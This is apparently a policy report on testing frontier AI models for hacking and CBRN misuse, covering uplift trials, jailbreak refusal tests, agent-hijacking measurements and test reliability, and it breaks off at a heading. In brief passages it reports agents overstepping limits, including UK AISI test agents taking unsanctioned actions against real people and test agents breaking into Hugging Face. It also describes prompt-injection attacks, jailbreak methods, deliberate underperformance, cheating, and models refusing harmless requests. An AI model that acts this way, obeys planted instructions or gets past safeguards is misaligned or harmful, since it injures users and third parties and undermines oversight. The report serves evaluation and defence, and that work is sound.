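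Tests of this kind also become too easy quickly. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and was only the second model to complete it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July the best model completed it in 7 of 10. Once models finish nearly every time, the range can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, and the testers need a harder range, preferably with defenders. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so outsiders can now keep looking for better ways to use the model than the institutes tried in July.

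### Questions and expert probing in biology and chemistry

A hacking test can use real flaws on isolated computers. Nobody can ethically ask a volunteer to make a biological or chemical weapon, so testers in these fields have to use less direct methods, mainly question sets, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. In one common format, the model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

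A low score on a good question set is more informative than a high one, and high scores are now common. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which may be most relevant to real risks. A centre that keeps averaging scores across all the old questions could miss this progress.

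In expert red-teaming, a specialist poses as an attacker and questions the model at length. The specialist can follow up on vague answers and recognise dangerous ones that no question writer anticipated. Brent and McKelvey (2025) used such examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* to argue that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

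Experts know which questions to ask and which answers to ignore, and a real novice may not. The study also lacks a comparison with what the same person could have found through a search engine. An earlier study, also from RAND, included one. It randomly assigned 15 red teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. It tested models from the summer of 2023, so it doesn't contradict Brent and McKelvey's claim about newer ones, but it shows why a frightening transcript alone is not enough to establish uplift.

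### Trials with a control group

A randomised uplift trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. Everyone gets the same task, and graders don't know who had the AI. If the groups are large enough, the difference in their results is a fair estimate of what the AI added.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest public trial, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had only internet search, and some had a model that was not yet public. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Specialists then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

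The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. They also asked the specialists how often the model's instructions were as good as an expert's.

| Field | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
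| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show why testers need a control group. The model gave expert-level instructions about equally often in both fields but produced material uplift in only one. A test that graded only the model's answers would have rated the two fields about equally dangerous.

"No" in the last column means that the improvement did not meet the rule, which is fairly demanding. In the chemical scenario, people who revised their plans with the model improved on the practical side of the attack, such as avoiding the police, but not on the science. A less strict rule might have counted that. The larger weakness is that nobody carried out the plans, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the chances of success are specialists' guesses.

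Evaluators can also compare two models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3 and no other source. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already download. The comparison alone can't support the report's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because both could be much better than a search engine. The report also notes the small sample and an outlier.

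Graders can check tasks that people do entirely on a computer against right answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those who also had AI models. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

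Zhang and colleagues summarised this as novices with AI being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeated the figure in those words. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. That is still a big effect, but using 4.16 in a risk estimate as a multiplier on success would overstate it.

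On one set, the AI made no clear difference. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the AI's advantage. At least some of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from the AI helping people find the right source quickly, which would matter less to an attacker who already has that source.

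### In the laboratory

Two public trials have gone further and put novices in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task is harmless, but it uses techniques that could also help someone with bad intentions. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time.

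The researchers also found that their task was too easy. They helped participants who got stuck, and most people could finish with only the internet. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, even a very capable AI can't raise the success rate much.

The other trial had the opposite problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Active Site assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and nobody taught them the techniques.

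The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did so, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result leaves open whether AI gives uplift in the laboratory. The interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work turned out to be much harder than that, so a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

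Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit from AI. In growing human cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

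A trial like this takes a lot of people and time. Active Site paid its participants by the hour for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were more than six months old. The centre couldn't run such a trial for each new model, so it would have to use cheaper tests most of the time and occasionally check them against a laboratory trial.

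### Why good answers may not lead to success

Participants in Zhang's study and Active Site's used roughly the same generation of models. AI more than tripled the accuracy of Zhang's participants on computer-based tasks, but Active Site's participants were no more likely to complete their laboratory work with it. Several things could explain the gap.

Laboratory work requires practical skill. A novice has to keep samples free of contamination and recognise when cells look unhealthy, and written advice may not help much. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

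Novices also aren't very good at using the models. Experts write the clear questions in question sets, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%.

Small errors add up. If a procedure has ten steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of giving the right advice on each, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. A 90% score on a question set would look excellent, but most people who followed the model's advice would get at least one step wrong.

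A later review of Active Site's records suggests that wrong advice mattered more than it first seemed. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the obstacle seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count.

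This makes the trial less reassuring than it was in February. Lack of practical skill is likely to remain an obstacle for a while, but developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% could be misleading too, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better in the laboratory. The best way to find out would be to repeat the trial with current models.

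Laboratory results can also be better than computer tests predict. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. All three laboratory experiments worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. In the laboratory, people showed the model error messages until its program ran, but in the simulation it didn't always check its work. Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill, which would make tests of novices at a lab bench less relevant.

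The trials leave out people with some university training in biology, who may matter more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that these people may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. They are also already closer to being able to do harm. Neither laboratory trial tested people with real laboratory experience.

A large uplift in a trial would not mean an equally large increase in risk. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

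### Secret tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons

CAISI's public reports contain much more about hacking than about weapons. The Kimi K3 assessment covers no biology or chemistry. The GLM-5.2 report includes sensitive biological questions from a private set, but CAISI checked only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The report therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than American models to discuss dangerous biology, but not whether its answers would help an attacker.

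There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret besides protecting classified nuclear knowledge. A published list of the questions that matter most, with correct answers, would guide attackers. Questions that appear online can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the impression left by Active Site's trial because they had access to its records and transcripts. If the centre did all its biological testing in secret, only people with clearances could do the same. Active Site's approach is a possible compromise for some of the work. Active Site used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and an advisory board that included national security experts considered the risks of publishing before approving the paper.

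Little is public about nuclear and radiological testing. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, presents its partnership with OpenAI as a way to improve protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the experiment it describes is the one with insulin. The Amazon trial is the most detailed public source on both fields. In its nuclear scenario, participants planned how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border. They did not have to design a weapon, so the finding of no material uplift doesn't cover weapon design.

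For nuclear weapons, knowledge may also be less of an obstacle than material. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can control the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, whereas biological materials are easier to get and skill in using them is one of the main barriers. If so, a model that supplies only knowledge would matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

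Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in only one field, radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In response, the developer added training examples and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

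## Testing the protections on a system

The update in the Amazon trial may have reduced how much information the model gives out without removing any of it from the model. To find out, evaluators have to test the same model twice, once with the filters off and once in the version released to the public.

A single test can't measure both a system's capabilities and its protections. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also tried its hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. A score from that test would have made Opus 4.7 look bad at hacking, even though it was the more capable of the two.

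When CAISI tested protections in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, it used the public versions of the American models, which included filters. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters because someone who runs a downloaded copy would have none. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but it can't show whether Z.ai did a worse job than the American companies of training its model to refuse harmful requests, because the filters also protected the American models.

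Testing without filters can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. Agents with open internet access and some filters disabled had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reported that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic, whose models were involved, replied that the test conditions did not represent its production models. That is true of any test with the filters off, so the incident reveals little about the risk to ordinary customers. It does show that the centre would need to seal off its test networks.

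### Refusals

The simplest measure of protection is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking. It gave each a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders have good reasons to ask many of the same questions. It sent each model the requests directly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. AI graders decided whether each answer fully complied.

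GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with and without a jailbreak. But the set is small, so even a model that refused all 30 might answer nearly 10% of similar requests.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, by counting keywords it had listed for each question. A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless, so counting only agreement would overstate the danger. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to the hacking requests less detailed. But a keyword count can't distinguish correct instructions from wrong ones that use the same words.

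The results were much worse when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either.

The results probably differed because the exploit tasks had no openly malicious purpose. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is worth fixing, and a model that refused would be less useful to them. But real attackers have no reason to announce their intentions, so the agent result is probably a better guide to misuse than the result from the 30 requests.

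CAISI described GLM-5.2 as moderately robust to public jailbreaks. But in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking. Forum talk is weak evidence, and both accounts could be true if the hackers were using methods outside CAISI's set of 30.

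In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models did.

These tests do not penalise models for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every request, including a student's question about how vaccines work, would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also gives credit for answering harmless requests and tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The centre would need a similar index, because developers judged on refusals alone could improve their scores by making their models less useful.

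### Hijacked agents

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a hijacking, where the user's agent follows instructions planted through a prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

CAISI's test puts an agent in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents. The July assessment used 31 public attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that chance successes in the first set would not distort the result.

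None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task hidden in one place, so its ranking is less certain to hold elsewhere.

DeepSeek's models had done far worse in September 2025, when CAISI compared three of them with four American models. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

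"12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to use an agent would want to know which. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of the tasks, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Even 4% is high for an assistant that reads hundreds of emails a week, if attackers can write to it freely.

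Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek findings showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Less than a year later, GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, resisted every public hijacking attack, which suggests that country of origin is a poor guide to this weakness. Test results for the specific model would be a better guide, but buyers can't always find them. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capabilities, censorship and adoption, but had no results on refusals or hijacking.

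### Known attacks and new ones

An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. CAISI showed this with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for testing, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

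GLM-5.2 has a perfect record against public attacks, but developers can train a model against any attack that is already public. The record shows that an attacker would need something new, but it doesn't show how long finding it would take.

Attackers can also try again. In the same study, CAISI repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks kept failing while others succeeded easily. The tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. An average across them is therefore a poor input for a risk estimate, which needs each task's success rate and the harm it would do.

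Public competitions are a good way to find new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

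If the participants spread their attempts evenly, even a rate of 0.5% means roughly 100 successful attacks on the most resistant model. Successes also rose steadily with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

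Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Testers with little time should therefore develop their attacks on the most resistant model available. The organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Repeating it is useful because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

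### Testing with the developer's help

Some weaknesses are in the software around a model, and a test of the model alone would miss them. In July 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI had at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

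UK AISI spent that summer testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it versions of its models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. By the end, finding a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of biological requests required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

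This suggests that testers could report how many hours of expert work a jailbreak took and how many warnings it set off. Those numbers would be a better measure than whether testers found a jailbreak, since skilled testers with enough time usually do. If the hours went from 10 to 200 between two versions of a product, readers would know that the protections had improved, even though testers broke both. OpenAI did not report the hours or the number of warnings.

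### Open-weight models and stolen weights

Anyone who retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals also has no filters to get past and no account that can be suspended. CAISI measured only how easily people could misuse these models through prompts, so it calls its results a lower bound on the misuse they allow. For example, a model that answers 10% of malicious requests under the best public jailbreak may answer nearly all of them once someone has removed its refusals.

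For a determined attacker, an open-weight model's capability score matters more than its refusal score. The refusal score still helps predict what casual users will get from an unmodified copy. A third test, on a copy with its trained refusals removed, would be worth adding. It would probably change little for exploits, where GLM-5.2 never refused, but it could matter a lot in biology. Testers could also record how much the removal cost.

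Hijacking scores don't have this problem. The person running the model is the potential victim, and has no reason to remove its resistance.

The timing of tests also matters. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights went online. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives testers a chance to finish before the weights are public.

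If someone steals the weights of a closed American model, they can run it without the filters, monitoring and bans that produced its good scores, just as they could with an open-weight model. The reliability of those scores therefore depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

Assessing how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft requires a security inspection rather than a test of the model. Inspectors check who can reach the weights, how many copies exist and whether an alarm would sound if someone started to move a copy out. They can also hire a team to try to steal a dummy file. Some of these checks produce measurements. If the weights take up one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying them over the network takes about 28 hours, which gives the security staff about a day to notice. But an insider who carries the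 weights out on a hard drive avoids the limit.

Inspectors usually summarise such an inspection as a security level, defined by the kind of attacker the protections should stop. Researchers at RAND proposed five levels in 2024, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the NSA write a playbook on protecting AI developers and their data centres, and identify the levels of security that would require government involvement, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). A level is safer to publish than a list of weaknesses, which would help thieves. Assigning one still requires judgement, because testers cannot stage a full attack by a foreign intelligence service.

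H.R. 9363 would have the centre support voluntary standards for data centre and hardware security, but does not explicitly require the centre to inspect developers. Anything a developer shared about its security would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to publication.

### The seven threats in the bill

Most public testing covers two of the seven threats that H.R. 9363 lists.

| Threat | Public measurements | What is mostly missing |
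|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Many: refusal rates, detail scores | The effort needed to find a new one |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Many: hijacking rates, competitions | Attacks that unfold over several turns |
| Data leakage | Some: hijacked agents that steal codes or files | Leaks of training data |
| Model tampering | Few | The cost of removing refusals or adding hidden behaviour |
| Model extraction | Few | The number of attempts and the quality of the copies |
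| Model serialization attacks | Few | How often shared model files contain malicious code |
| Supply chain attacks | Few | How often a compromised component reaches users |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no results for the last four of the seven threats listed in H.R. 9363. One reason is that testers can study the first three by giving a model inputs and grading what it does, but studying the others mostly requires examining files, suppliers or customer accounts. The list leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A bill from Mark Warner's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) includes it. The director could add it to the H.R. 9363 list, since the seven threats are a minimum.

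Serialization attacks, which hide code in a model file, should be among the easier attacks to measure because software can scan the file before anyone opens it. The security company HiddenLayer warned that running DeepSeek-R1 locally could require enabling a setting that lets code supplied with the model run. The centre could scan the most downloaded models and publish the share that the scans flag.

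Supply chain attacks are harder to detect. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its set-up. A copy altered to misbehave only in rare circumstances would probably have matched those scores too. Such tampering is plausible, since OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026.

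The U.S. Congress may order a count of extraction attacks. A pending bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, describes the unauthorised extraction of closed models' weights and other technical characteristics as a threat to national security. It would give federal agencies 180 days to assess who is carrying out these attacks and how many took place in the previous two years, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. The count would be a minimum, because an extraction attack can look like heavy use by an ordinary customer. Developers with better detection would also seem to suffer more attacks. The centre could get a more comparable figure by letting a team use a fixed number of queries to train a copy of a consenting developer's model, then measuring how close the copy's scores came to the original's.

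## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

A test score can be too low if the testers set the model up badly or the model deliberately underperforms, and too high if the model has seen the answers or cheats. Luck can also push the score either way when the model gets few attempts. The score alone rarely shows these errors, so evaluators and readers need separate checks.

| Check | Failure it catches | What the checker needs |
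|---|---|---|
| Calculate a confidence interval | A difference that is only luck | The number of attempts and successes |
| Ask whether the error range covers other tasks of the same kind | A range that is too narrow | The results for each task |
| Vary the budget, tools and prompts | Poor elicitation | Extra runs |
| Use unpublished tasks and choose them in advance | Memorised answers, or a flattering choice of tests | Private tasks and a dated commitment |
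| Solve each task in the intended way | Broken tasks | A working solution |
| Read the transcripts | Cheating | A full record of each run |
| Present the same tasks under different descriptions | A model that holds back | Hundreds of tasks |

### Luck

Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. The best two American models completed it in six and seven. Testers want to know the underlying success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if they ran the test indefinitely, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate.

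A 95% confidence interval shows how rough. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

limits = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the share that succeeded, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Kimi K3, *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 10. The first two terms add up to 0.292. The square root is 0.136, which becomes 0.267 when multiplied by 1.96. Dividing 0.292 ± 0.267 by 1.384 gives limits of 0.018 and 0.404.

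| Successes on The Last Ones | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |

The range matters a lot to an attacker, who would need five attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success if Kimi K3's true success rate is 40%, but 114 attempts if it is 2%.

These results don't show which of the two American models is better. Kimi K3 is probably worse than the better of them, even though their intervals just touch, because two equally good models would produce a gap as large as one against seven only about 2% of the time. A hundred attempts per model would narrow each interval to about 10 percentage points either side. UK AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 cost $46, so a hundred would cost $4,600, which is affordable for a cheap model.

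A score of zero also has a confidence interval. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits in ExploitBench. If its true success rate were 7%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 (0.93 to the 41st power). At a true rate of 3%, the chance would be 29%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible after a run of failures, which is about 7% here. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3 rarely completes such exploits, but it doesn't rule out that it can.

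Readers should also check whether a margin of error is a standard error or a 95% interval. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's score on capture-the-flag challenges as 39.3 ± 2.9, where 2.9 is the standard error. The 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 34% to 45%. But in the Kimi K3 assessment, the error bars on the charts are 95% intervals. Anyone who compared the two reports without noticing this difference would think the GLM-5.2 scores were about twice as precise as they are.

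### These tasks or others like them

In February 2026 CAISI and another part of NIST published NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of AI benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, testers often report an average score without stating their assumptions about it. The score could measure either benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the exact tasks in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks.

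Suppose testers run 100 tasks ten times each, and a system solves the same 60 every time and never solves the other 40. Another round would almost certainly give 60% again, so the estimate of its benchmark accuracy is nearly exact. But a different set of 100 tasks might have included 52 or 67 it could solve. The standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%.

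If instead the system had a 60% chance of success on every task, the 1,000 runs would be like 1,000 separate tasks. The standard error would be 1.5 points, and the interval would be 57% to 63%. The average is the same in both cases, so testers can't calculate the right interval from it alone. They also need a statistical model, which is a stated set of assumptions about how results vary between tasks and between runs. NIST wants evaluators to disclose which model they chose and its assumptions.

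This distinction helps interpret CAISI's own July assessment, which gave Mythos Preview 57.2 ± 1.1 on ExploitBench. If the ± 1.1 also covered uncertainty about other software flaws, the model's scores on the benchmark's 41 flaws would have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, roughly equal to one of the 16 flags available for each flaw. Leading models complete some of the exploits and fail at others, so their scores almost certainly vary more than that. The ± 1.1 therefore probably covers only the uncertainty in the model's score on these 41 flaws. Officials usually care about generalized accuracy, since attackers can look for flaws outside the benchmark.

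NIST's preferred method, the generalized linear mixed model, estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging and had narrower intervals, but the method requires more assumptions.

Repeating questions also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they were more consistent across repeats of the same question on one set than on the other. That difference matters for security because an attacker who can keep trying gains a lot from a model that sometimes succeeds at every task, but nothing from repeating a task the model always fails.

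Test conditions can also limit how far a score generalises. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared results from APIs, the connections that programmers use, with results from the chatbots that most people use. In its statistical model, differences between questions accounted for ten times as much variance as differences between systems. CAISI tests closed American models through APIs, so its scores may not apply to the chatbots.

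### Poor elicitation

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's ranking. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 maths problems, it used a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommended. The prompt asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. A drop that large would have moved GLM-5.2 from second of five models to last on one of the three maths tests.

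A test result also depends on the token budget, which is how many tokens the model may use. UK AISI reported earlier in 2026 that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, and it saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Testers should therefore report scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, it is a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do better.

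CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI attributed this to differences in the prompt, the token budget and the program that connects the model to its tools. Two competent laboratories can get different results from the same model and tasks, so a reader who finds a disagreement should compare those three settings before concluding that either laboratory made a mistake.

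Evaluators cannot prove that their elicitation has brought out the best a model can do. They can partly check by reproducing the developer's own scores, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, because developers have a strong incentive to get the best from their models. This check works less well for hacking and biology, where developers may publish no scores. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, published none for hacking.

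### Answers seen in advance

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions end up in a model's training data. The usual sign is that a model does well on public tests and worse on new ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI wrote. That doesn't prove contamination, because the private benchmark also tests a different kind of programming.

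The best protection is a held-out test, one that developers have never seen. NIST launched a programme called AITE in July 2026 to run models on held-out data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers can contribute a dataset and get back a comparison of leading models, and developers can submit models for testing.

Held-out tests become less reliable with use, because testers who send the questions to a closed model over the internet also send them to the developer's computers. Testers can ask the developer not to keep the questions, or retire a question after a few uses. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes. As a compromise, NIST has suggested sharing task solutions only with people who ask for them.

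Testers can also mislead by choosing which tests to report. Suppose two models are equally good and testers compare them on nine benchmarks, the number in CAISI's main table for GLM-5.2. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. Testers who wanted to claim that one model was better could then report only that comparison.

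Testers can commit to a set of tests before they see the model. If the tests are secret, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Committing in advance is particularly useful for a centre that also has to support American leadership in AI. A list written in advance may miss a new ability, so testers should be free to add tests later, as long as they label them as additions.

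### Cheating and the Hugging Face break-in

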